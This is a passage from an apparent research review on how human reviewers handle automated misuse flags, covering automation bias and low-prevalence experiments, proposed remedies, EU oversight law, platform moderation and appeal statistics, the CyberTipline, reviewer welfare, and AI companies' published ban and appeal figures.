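The type of mistake mattered far more than anything the researchers varied. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of suggestions that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure. In one table the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Misuse reviewers may have similar trouble with cases that depend on a fine point of policy.

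Beck and colleagues did not include a group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment shows what makes people accept more or fewer suggestions, but not whether people would have done better alone.

### Reviewing the same material with and without flags

Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) did compare the two in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*. They work at Anoki, which generates short video ads for online shops. AI judges check each ad for faults, such as a misplaced suitcase wheel, and reviewers accept or reject each finding with a thumbs up or down. Five employees reviewed 120 ads, divided into 562 scenes, with these findings on screen.

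The reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about the product. On a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, 26 of the judge's 56 flags were right, a precision of 46%. The reviewers appear to have accepted many wrong flags.

Agarwaal and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the reviewed ads probably had more faults than the separate set. The judge flagged 70% of their scenes and only 47% of the others, and when more scenes are faulty, a larger share of flags will be correct. A rough calculation supports this. In the separate set, the judge caught 26 of 29 faulty scenes and wrongly flagged 30 of 91 good ones. If these rates also held for the reviewed ads, a 70% flag rate would mean that about 65% of scenes were faulty and about 84% of flags were right. Accepting 75% of flags would then be slightly cautious. The researchers do not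 claim to know how much of the acceptance was over-trust, because nobody labelled the reviewed ads independently.

A second comparison used 60 of the same ads. With the findings on screen, a majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who could not see the findings marked 26% on average. One of them had reviewed these ads with the findings two weeks earlier, and that person's share fell from 57% to 19%. The findings clearly changed what people marked. Either reviewers overlook most faults without the findings, or they accept many faults that are not there when they see the findings, or both.

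Longer review time does not seem to explain the gap. Reviews with findings took a median of 4.1 minutes, compared with 2.9 minutes for reviews without findings. But even when reviews without findings lasted at least 4.1 minutes, reviewers marked only 35% of scenes.

The study also has some evidence that reviewers miss faults the judge did not flag. In scenes that several people reviewed, 26 of the 29 product faults the judge had not flagged were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 it had flagged. Some of those lone marks may have been mistakes, however.

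Reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 findings about mispronounced words. The judge that produced those findings had a precision of only 31% on independently labelled speech. Reviewers accepted findings of garbled text on a product in 90% of their votes, but findings of a wrong shape, colour or logo in only 61%. They apparently accepted findings more readily when they could easily check them.

The study is small, with five reviewers in the main round, two in the comparison and one who worked both ways. The interface may have encouraged agreement, because a thumb up copied the finding into the reviewer's answer. An ad is also much easier to judge than a conversation, because a reviewer can compare a suitcase with its catalogue photo but has no similar reference for a user's intentions. A wrong verdict is also more serious in misuse review, where a user may lose an account, than in ad review, where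 the company loses a scene.

### Experts and professional moderators

Studies in other fields disagree about how common automation bias is. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined 37 studies in which people analysed data or made decisions with AI help. Nine found automation bias and four did not. The evidence was weaker for experts doing their own kind of work. (The review's subgroup counts add up to ten, so the figure of nine is approximate.)

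Such a tally is a poor measure of the size of the effect, since it counts a tiny study as much as a large one. The difference between experts and others is plausible, because experts can often judge the raw material without help. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that overloaded users sometimes accept every recommendation and sometimes stop using the system, and that nobody knows why they do one rather than the other.

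Misuse reviewers may not be experts on every case they review. Someone who has applied a harassment policy for three years is an expert on harassment, but may be unable to tell whether a request about fermentation equipment is for ordinary brewing or a step towards a biological weapon. In that case, the reviewer would depend much more on the flag.

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment on professionals. Twenty-five experienced moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. They saw a third of the posts without any explanation, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with the relevant words highlighted and labelled, for example as the target of an insult.

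To imitate a detector's errors, the researchers included harmless posts, which made up 10% of the total. In the settings with explanations, these posts came with a false explanation of why they broke the rules. Another 10% were hateful posts with a wrong explanation. The researchers edited the errors by hand to make them convincing.

The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, even on harmless posts that came with false explanations. Each setting included about 2,000 judgements of harmless posts, so the experiment would probably have detected a large drop. By contrast, Calabrese and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which wrong explanations risked changing crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful.

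This result is reassuring but narrow. The study compared types of explanation and did not test whether a flag itself affects moderators. The posts were short, and 90% of them were hateful, whereas most flags in a misuse queue may be false alarms. The moderators' accuracy without explanations ranged from 73% to 92%, but the study measured this against crowdworkers' labels, which may be wrong.

### When real cases are rare

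A reviewer who is not biased towards the detector may still miss real cases because they are rare, a problem called the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool, a rough imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

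Later experiments have mostly confirmed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans and colleagues reported in 2013 that radiologists missed 30% of cancers when test mammograms were mixed into their ordinary work, where cancer is rare, but 12% when half of the images showed cancer. Researchers mainly disagree about the cause. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that most of the extra misses disappeared if people could take back their last answer, which suggests that some were slips by people who had got used to pressing "no". Wolfe's group then found that the effect persisted with more realistic baggage images, even when people could correct themselves. The group argues that people demand more evidence before saying yes when targets are rare, rather than becoming worse at seeing them.

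For a review queue, the relevant rate is the share of flags that are real cases. In the 100-million example, that share was 0.94% with the classifier alone and 30% after the judge had checked its flags. If Wolfe's figures applied, reviewers would miss about 30% of the 950 real cases they received from the classifier alone and confirm 665. With the judge, they would receive 855 real cases, miss between 7% and 16% of them, and confirm about 720 to 795. The earlier calculation assumed that reviewers catch 90% of real cases in both setups, so they confirmed more with the classifier alone (855) than with the judge (770). If rarity affects reviewers as much as Wolfe's figures suggest, the cascade finds more misuse even though the judge discards 95 real cases.

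All of this evidence comes from pictures, and reading may be different. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues asked people to pick out unethical research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to reject proposals they would have accepted earlier. If misuse reviewers behave the same way, they will become too strict with harmless users when misuse is rare. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger for conversations.

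There is even less evidence on false-alarm fatigue for this kind of work. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, volunteers heard alarms while they were busy with another task. About nine in ten responded to alarms at roughly the rate they expected alarms to be genuine. A reviewer who similarly confirmed 30% of flags, regardless of content, would confirm only about 257 of the 855 real cases. Reviewers should do much better because they can read the conversation, but they are probably similarly inclined to dismiss flags.

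People who can have a detector switched off may do so if it raises too many false alarms. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) mentions that its researchers ran a model that reported toxic comments to the moderators of a Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to shut it down for that reason. This is a single anecdote, and employees reviewing AI misuse do not have that option, so they can only give flagged cases less attention.

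### Remedies

One way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the detector's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people think before relying on AI advice, with 199 participants who were choosing ingredients for meals. Together, the three methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. The ad study suggests that hiding a detector's findings could cause misuse reviewers to overlook real faults, so they would need to see the findings at some point. Having them record a first verdict and then showing them the flag would in principle protect against both automation bias and missed faults, but each case would take longer.

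A detector could also show its verdict only when its confidence is high. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding low-confidence AI advice did less harm overall but increased false negatives. One possible reason is that people treat the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. A missing score in a misuse queue could have the same effect.

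Blind second review, in which another person judges the case without knowing the first verdict, can reduce either type of error, but not both at once. At the assumed error rates, the first reviewers in the cascade dismiss 85 real cases and 1,900 harmless ones each day.

| Cases that get a second review | Extra reviewer hours a day | Real cases confirmed in the end | Harmless cases confirmed in the end |
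|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 770 | 100 |
| Confirmed cases, with both reviewers having to agree | 44 | 693 | 5 |
| Dismissed cases, with either reviewer able to confirm | 99 | 847 | 195 |

A company might therefore check confirmed cases before a ban or a referral, and dismissed cases only in categories where a miss could be catastrophic. The table assumes that the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, 69% of people accepted the mistake that broke the rules, so in most pairs of reviewers at least one would have accepted it, and in nearly half both would have.

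*Venire* (2024) describes a less labor-intensive version for online communities. A model trained on moderation logs predicts which cases moderators will disagree about and sends only those to a panel. In a small study, moderators said the panel helped them decide difficult cases with more confidence. This does not show that their decisions were more accurate, and such a model cannot pick out cases that all moderators get wrong in the same way.

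Planted cases, which can also measure recall, may keep reviewers alert. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to counter the low-prevalence effect. Most failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find more of the rare targets afterwards. Such sessions are more practical than planting cases constantly. To raise the share of real-looking cases in the classifier's queue from 0.94% to 10%, a company would have to plant about 10,200 a day, which would add 510 hours of review daily. Practice also has to resemble the job, since reviewers who learn to spot obvious planted cases may not get better at spotting subtle ones.

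There is better evidence that explanations save time than that they prevent mistakes. At Snapchat, highlighting and labelling words cut the average decision time from about 18.1 seconds by 1.3 seconds, or 7.4%. Quoting the policy rule saved no time, and most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. Beck and colleagues cite work in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was right. When an account has months of history, highlighting could also make reviewers more likely to overlook whatever the detector did not highlight.

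An explanation that argues against the reviewer may work differently. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) had 893 people write notes on political posts and revise them after feedback from a language model. Among people who engaged with the feedback, counterarguments improved the notes most, but people were less likely to engage with counterarguments. The study measured how helpful other people found the notes, so it doesn't show that counterarguments make verdicts more accurate.

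The evidence for rotation, meaning regular changes of task or reviewer, comes from one person. One of the two people who reviewed ads without findings marked product faults in 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, while their median review time fell from 4.4 to 1.5 minutes. The same person's marks showed no such decline when findings were on screen. The other reviewer also sped up but marked about as many faults at the end as at the start. This is a reason to test shorter sessions, but it isn't enough to determine how long a session should be.

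The experiments suggest two simpler changes, although nobody has tested them on misuse. The first, from Beck and colleagues, is to have one group judge whether suggestions are right and another correct the wrong ones, so that reviewers don't create more work for themselves by calling a suggestion wrong. A misuse team could likewise have one person decide whether a conversation breaks the rules and another prepare the ban. The second is to ask reviewers about every aspect of a case, as Anoki does with ads, whether or not a judge has flagged it. In 60 of the 88 Anoki reviews that marked a problem with the script, the script judge had found nothing. A form that asked only about flagged aspects would have had no place to record those problems.

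### Laws that rely on human oversight

Lawmakers often require human reviewers to protect against automated mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies can make matters worse, because including a human makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and gives its owners somebody else to blame. Green instead proposes *institutional oversight*, which would require a public agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

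The EU's AI Act takes the approach Green criticises, though its drafters knew about automation bias. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output, and to disregard or reverse that output. At least two people must separately confirm an identification made by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities may be exempt.

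These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the EU diplomatic service's website, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. An AI company's misuse detectors probably fall outside Article 14 anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice, and does not mention a company's moderation of its own service.

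Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough. The company that provides the system must enable this awareness, but over-reliance occurs in the organisation that uses the system, and may depend on workload, motivation and management that the provider doesn't control. The duty would also be hard to enforce, since proving that a reviewer was biased usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself, and recommend that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias.

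This is more a proposal to repair oversight than a rebuttal of Green. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, also complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

A defender of human review could reply that imperfect reviewers are still better than none. With the cascade, if reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of false alarms, 100 of about 2,000 innocent users a day would face a sanction. That number would rise to 1,500 if reviewers confirmed 75%, and each of those users would be told that a person had checked the decision. The strength of the reply therefore depends on the reviewers' actual error rate, and Green wants institutions to produce this kind of evidence before they rely on human oversight.

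## Operating records from online platforms

Social media companies have run review queues on real cases for well over a decade, and EU law now requires them to publish figures on the results. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment could. But nobody knows the right answer in most cases, and the companies still choose much of what they count.

### How Facebook ran its queues in 2021

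Platforms call the staff who enforce their rules *trust-and-safety* teams. In *QUEST* (2021), Makhijani, Shah and colleagues describe a simulator that Facebook (now Meta) used to plan the work of thousands of reviewers. It replays past cases so that managers can see the probable effects of a new ranking or a staff move before they try it.

Facebook's unit of work was the *job*, one review task for one piece of content. A job began when a user reported something or a classifier flagged it. The system could also create new jobs from an existing one, for example by splitting a report about a whole page into separate jobs for its posts. Two users who reported the same post at different times created two jobs, so the job count overstated the number of posts under review.

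The system sorted jobs into queues by attributes such as language, region and suspected violation. One queue might hold suspected hate speech from a single country. Reviewers could take jobs only from queues that matched their listed skills. If no suitable reviewer was available, for instance because of a language barrier, the job moved to another queue. Reviewers could dismiss a job, pass it on or act on the content, and some videos went back into the queue for later review. As a future improvement, Makhijani and colleagues suggest matching each job to the reviewer with the best record on similar content.

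A formula ranked the jobs within each queue. For posts that were spreading fast, one version was

priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

where the p's are the probabilities that a post concerns civic matters, health or COVID-19, and the w's are weights that managers choose. With every weight at 4, a post that is 90% likely to concern health and should get 10,000 views scores 36,000. It goes ahead of an ordinary post with 30,000 expected views. In simulations, a weight of 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of these topics, at a modest cost to overall coverage. The formula ranks by reach and topic alone, and a post about health may be harmless. Facebook's broader measure, *review value*, could also take in the severity of the violation and the time a review takes.

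Managers also had to rank whole groups of queues. In one simulation, a strict priority order kept waits short for the top group and produced the most review value when reviewers were scarce. With more reviewers, giving each group a fixed share of their time did better, because the strict order put some valuable jobs last.

The staffing example shows how little slack such a system may have. Facebook considers giving its reviewers in Texas an extra queue. Total reviewer hours stay at 1,660, but the share spent on jobs rises from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time from a job's arrival to its decision rises from 189 seconds to 1,343. This sevenfold increase is close to what the textbook queueing model would predict. Planners could also copy past jobs to imitate the surge around an election, or remove reviewers with a particular skill.

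Makhijani and colleagues relied on simulation because queueing theory usually assumes steady arrivals and capacity that matches demand, and Facebook's queues had neither. Their graphs use simulated data with disguised scales, so the paper is good evidence of how the system worked but not of its performance.

### Language models in the queue

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would use automated detection mainly for illegal and severe content, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and would wait for a user report before acting on less severe violations. In its integrity report for the first quarter of that year, Meta wrote that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. It was already using them to take posts that were very likely harmless out of review queues. In March 2026 it said that it would rely less on outside review companies as newer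 AI systems took on more of the work, including repetitive reviews of graphic content.

TikTok has also shifted toward automated moderation. In 2025 it planned to cut about 150 trust-and-safety jobs in Berlin and hundreds in Britain, and said automation already accounted for about 85% of the rule-breaking content it removed.

A language model that clears posts from the queue works like the judge in the 100-million example, so nobody sees its wrong dismissals unless someone samples the posts it cleared. Meta's statement about outperforming people is hard to assess without knowing who decided which was right when a model and a reviewer disagreed. The 85% figure measures how much of the removal work is automatic, but not how often the removals are correct.

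### Estimating what enforcement missed

Platforms estimate missed violations by measuring *prevalence*, usually defined as the share of content views that are of rule-breaking content. A platform draws a random sample of views and has reviewers label the content that users saw. Facebook put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.10% to 0.11% in the third quarter of 2020. Reviewers' mistakes distort the estimate, so Facebook built a system, CLARA, that combines several reviewers' decisions and estimates how often each reviewer confuses one label with another.

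Counting views gives more weight to a post that a million people saw than to one that ten people saw. That makes sense for hate speech on a public page, but much less sense for a threat sent to one person. In *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) mention two further weaknesses of a plain count, which treats mild and severe violations alike and ignores that some viewers suffer more than others from the same post.

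A random sample of views also works badly for rare harms. A sample of 100,000 views would contain about 100 views of hate speech at Facebook's 2020 rate, but almost certainly none of a harm that users see once in ten million views. Halevy and colleagues say that, for this reason, prevalence cannot measure child safety. Facebook instead used the percentage of its enforcement actions that began with an AI flag, which shows how the known cases were found but does not count the ones that nobody found.

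The same problem affects the *proactive rate*, the share of the violations a platform acted on that it found before any user reported them. Facebook's was about 95% for hate speech in 2020. Documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 included an internal estimate that Facebook acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech. Both figures can be right. If a platform removes 40 of 1,000 hateful posts, and it found 38 of those 40 before any user reported them, its proactive rate is 95% and its recall is 4%.

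Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, replied that removals were the wrong thing to look at, because the company also shows doubtful posts to fewer people, and that prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters. This is a fair argument for using prevalence to measure what users see, but it does not show that the proactive rate measures what a detector misses.

Prevalence is most useful when reported alongside a measure of wrongful removals. After changing its policy in January 2025, Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes and partly to more sharing of such content, but the figures do not show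 how much each contributed.

### What appeals reveal

When Meta announced that policy, it estimated that one or two in ten of its removals might have been mistakes. Few companies have volunteered such a figure. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to give users reasons for a restriction, let them complain, and report how many decisions they reverse after complaints. Platforms must also publish indicators of the error rate of their automated systems, and the largest must say how many reviewers they have for each EU language.

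According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million decisions since 2024, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. This rate covers only challenged decisions, so the error rate across all decisions could be different. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 40,000 users appeal and 12,000 of them win. The error rate is 1.2% if all the users who did not appeal had broken the rules, and 30% if they were wronged as often as those who appealed. Appeals data alone cannot narrow this range, and the reviewer who hears the appeal may also be wrong.

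Users who reported a post can also complain when the platform leaves it up, so the Act produces some evidence about misses. This evidence covers only misses that someone noticed and pursued. Disputes that reach independent settlement bodies are an even narrower selection. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

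The platforms supply most of these data themselves. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci) examined 353 million records that eight large platforms submitted to the EU's public database of moderation decisions in its first 100 days. It found many inconsistencies, especially in X's records. Platforms also reported in their own formats until the European Commission introduced a common template in 2025, so older comparisons between companies are unreliable.

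### The CyberTipline

US companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which has run the CyberTipline since 1998, tries to locate the user and then passes the report to the police. The system is a clear example of what happens when automated detectors feed a queue run by another organization.

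The number of reports rose from 1.1 million in 2014 to 36.2 million in 2023, according to *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024). For this Stanford Internet Observatory study, they interviewed 66 people, including police officers, lawyers, and staff of platforms and NCMEC. Facebook and Instagram together sent 82% of the platforms' reports in 2023, while Apple sent 267, though a low number may mean that a company does little to look for abuse material.

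Police capacity did not grow nearly as fast. In 2023 the 61 regional task forces that investigate such crimes received 908,762 reports, an average of about 15,000 each, or 41 a day. Their main federal grant was $40.8 million, or about $45 per report. They also train local police and carry out undercover work. One interviewee said that a platform can detect, report and suspend in milliseconds, while an investigation takes months.

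Grossman and colleagues concluded that the core problem was both the volume of reports and the difficulty of telling which ones were serious. Two reports, each about one person who uploaded one image, can look almost identical, and only an investigation shows that one uploader is abusing a child and the other is not. In one case, a report about a single image led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. One officer said that many big cases came from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating.

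Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%. These figures are another case of selective labels. Officers learn the truth only about the reports they pursue, so nobody knows how many of the others would have led to an abuser. Officers also disagree about how many reports are usable. One in a local department called 90% of them "garbage", while another in a well-resourced department thought very few were truly unactionable.

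Platforms cause part of the difficulty. Some leave important fields of the form blank. The law requires platforms to report abuse images even when users share them as memes or out of outrage, as many do, but platforms often fail to tick the box that would let police set these reports aside. An employee at one platform that had only recently begun reporting believed it was best to over-report, and asked the researchers if that was right. Priority labels are also a problem. Officers said they stop all other work for a high-priority report, only to find that the offender is in another country, commonly in West Africa.

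Platforms also disagree about whether to include their suspicions in reports. One officer kept receiving reports about accounts that looked hacked, but the only sign of hacking in them was a list of password changes. He would have set the reports aside if the platform had written that it suspected hacking. Some platforms refuse to state suspicions because a wrong guess could damage a prosecution. Grossman and colleagues favour one platform's practice of giving its assessment and asking the police to verify it.

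### What police may open

US police may need a warrant to open a file that no one at the company has viewed. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If an employee has already viewed an image, police may view it without a warrant because they are only repeating a private search. In *Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that this does not cover a file that no employee had opened. An earlier ruling, *Ackerman*, had treated NCMEC as part of the government, so its staff face the same limit. Two other appeals courts have allowed police to open unviewed files, and Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* urges the Supreme Court to settle whether a match with a previously viewed file is enough to let police open a file without a warrant.

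When a platform reports hash matches automatically, its staff save time and don't have to look at abuse images. But NCMEC then can't vet the files, and the reviewing in effect moves from the company to the police, who may need a warrant just to find out whether a report is urgent. That can take days or weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*. Some federal staff seek a warrant even when the company has ticked "File Viewed by Company", because they suspect that some platforms tick it if anyone has ever viewed a copy of the image.

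The same doctrine limits how far the system can improve. If the government told platforms to search, or how to search, courts might treat the platforms as government agents and throw out the evidence. Federal law therefore requires companies to report what they find but does not require them to look for it, and NCMEC hesitates to give written advice on what makes a good report.

*Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) describes several key improvements within months of the Stanford study. Congress also extended how long companies must keep reported material from 90 days to a year. Under the old limit, platforms had often deleted the evidence before an officer got to the case.

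### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The total was 36.2 million in 2023, and much of the drop comes from a change in 2024, when NCMEC began letting platforms bundle reports about a single viral incident. That year's 20.5 million reports covered 29.2 million incidents. The spread of encrypted messaging, which platforms cannot easily scan, probably explains some of the rest of the drop.

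NCMEC escalated about 53,000 of the 2025 reports, or one in 400, as urgent. It classed 18.8 million as referrals, which contain enough information for the police to act on, and 4.5 million as informational. These two figures add up to more than the total, perhaps because one report can go to several countries, so the share of useful reports cannot be calculated reliably from them. More than a tenth of the industry's reports lacked enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place.

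Reports with a link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. This looks like an explosion of AI-generated abuse images, but most of it came from one company's check of its training data. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| AI-linked reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| From Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
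| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without prompts | 145,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | 133,000 |
| Users uploading images and prompts to try to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
| Abuse material in other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other, such as grooming through chat | 3,000 |

Amazon and its subsidiaries sent 64,195 reports of all kinds in 2024, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). For 2025, Amazon lists 1,120,171 reports of suspected material and 26,500 of confirmed material. The suspected reports were not necessarily false alarms, since "suspected" may only mean that nobody checked. But the reports were about as little use to police as false alarms, because they identified neither an offender nor a victim.

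The public misread the numbers for months. In July 2025 the *New York Times* wrote of a flood of AI-created abuse material, based on 485,000 reports from the first half of the year. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society later pointed out that about 380,000 of them came from Amazon. The "Generative AI" box on the reporting form can mean several things, including that a company found an old photograph in its training data.

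Meta faced a similar complaint in a New Mexico trial in March 2026. State officials described many of its reports as "trash", and Meta's head of child safety policy blamed the federal reporting law (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). Both may have a point, because a company risks a fine if it fails to report, while the police have to deal with useless reports.

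### What the work does to reviewers

OpenAI's early detectors needed labelled examples of the material they were supposed to catch. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported for TIME that about three dozen employees of an outsourcing firm, Sama, labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence in late 2021 and early 2022. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama put the wages at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour and said that the $12.50 also covered other costs.

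Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and some passages ran to well over 1,000 words. A labeller handling 250 passages would have just over two minutes for each. Sama said the target was 70, which would allow almost eight minutes each. Time pressure probably affects the labels as well as the workers. One labeller asked OpenAI whether a story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence, and the document Perrigo saw contains no answer.

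All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally and counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that individual and group therapy was available at any time. Sama ended the contracts eight months early, after a separate dispute over illegal images. Some workers then lost their jobs, and most of the others lost a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content.

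Four interviews cannot show how common such harm is, and the other evidence for it also has gaps. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators over trauma. In Kenya, a psychiatrist examined 144 former Facebook moderators who were suing the company and found severe post-traumatic stress disorder in 81%. People who sue are probably worse off than their colleagues, and the study had no comparison group. A 2024 survey of moderators by Ruth Spence and colleagues found moderate to severe psychological distress in more than a quarter. Those who saw disturbing content more often were more distressed, though less so if they had supportive colleagues. Because the survey was done at a single point in time, it cannot establish that the content caused the distress, but the link with exposure makes this more likely.

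Researchers have tested few protections for reviewers properly. In 2019 Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishnan found that showing images in greyscale improved the mood of reviewers at Google, while full blurring made the work harder. Anubrata Das and colleagues tested blurring that reviewers could lift from part of an image. In their 2020 experiment with crowdworkers, it reduced exposure without making decisions slower or less accurate. Neither study followed people long enough to show whether such tools prevent illness.

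NCMEC relies more on sparing people from viewing copies of files that its analysts have already reviewed. The analysts review a file at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the list that companies use, and software then recognises later copies. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique, so this probably prevents a lot of repeat viewing.

None of these tools works well for conversations, because text has no colours to remove and is unreadable when blurred. A language model could summarise the worst passages, but the reviewer would then be judging the summary instead of the original text.

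### From platforms to AI services

An AI company can adopt many of these practices. It can route cases by language and expertise, hear appeals and publish how many decisions it reverses, and match uploaded images against NCMEC's list. It can also cause the same problems seen at the CyberTipline. NCMEC names twelve companies because more than half of their 2025 reports lacked a location, and four of them are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI. NCMEC noted marked improvements at Amazon and xAI in early 2026. OpenAI has proposed including the user's prompts in reports, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*. The prompts would help investigators judge intent if the investigators had time to read them.

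Relying on reports from other users carries over least well, because a private chat with an AI rarely involves anyone else. Meta could decide to wait for user reports of lesser violations because it could expect to receive some, but a chatbot company that did the same would learn of very few violations.

AI conversations also have no view counts to rank by, so prevalence would have to mean the share of conversations that break a rule. That share would be a poor measure of harm, because a thousand crude jokes would count a thousand times as much as one workable plan for a poisoning. The damage from the plan would also happen outside the service, where the company cannot measure it.

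The hardest difference to handle is the length of the material. Facebook's reviewers spent between a few seconds and many minutes on a job, which usually concerned one post. In the Brazilian case, the alleged plan had emerged over two months of conversation. A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute would need almost seven hours to read a history of 100,000 words, so most reviewers will see an excerpt or a summary. If the excerpt or summary leaves out the novelist's manuscript, or the other user's remarks about his brother-in-law, even a careful reviewer is likely to reach the wrong verdict.

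## What AI companies' published figures show

EU law requires social media platforms to publish figures on complaints and automated errors. AI companies have more freedom to choose what they release, and Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) publish different figures. The table combines the newest counts from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. They cover January to June 2026, except for the police referrals, which OpenAI announced separately and which cover July to September.

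| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised | Not given | Not given |
| Cases reviewed by a person | Not given | Not given |
| Accounts banned | 11.4 million | Not given |
| Appeals | 398,000 | Not given |
| Successful appeals | 42,000 | Not given |
| Referrals to police over possible violence | Not given | More than 200 |
| Reports to NCMEC about child abuse | 15,079 | 126,597 |
| Government requests for user data | In separate reports | 794 |

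The first two rows matter most for understanding a review queue, because outsiders cannot calculate the detectors' precision without those figures. Both companies also publish reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. Anthropic's report covers moderation and complaints for only certain features of Claude.ai, so it cannot fill these gaps for the whole service.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

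Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. If a reviewer had spent three minutes on each, as in the workload example, the bans alone would have taken 3,150 hours a day, which would require about 450 people working seven hours a day, every day of the week. Software therefore probably made most of these decisions, but Anthropic does not say how many bans followed human review.

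Anthropic does not break down its 11.4 million bans by reason. It can ban users for breaking its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its rules on the countries where people may use Claude. Someone who signs up from an unsupported country may have done nothing harmful with the model. The bans could be mostly for fraud and malware or mostly for signing up from unsupported countries. The figure also counts accounts rather than people, and one spammer can open thousands of accounts with a script.

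Users filed appeals equal to 3.5% of the bans. About 10.6% of the appeals succeeded, equal to 0.37% of the bans. As with appeals on social media, the error rate lies between the last two percentages. It is 0.37% if every wrongly banned user appealed, and 10.6%, or about 1.2 million wrongful bans, if Anthropic was wrong as often about users who did not appeal as about those who did.

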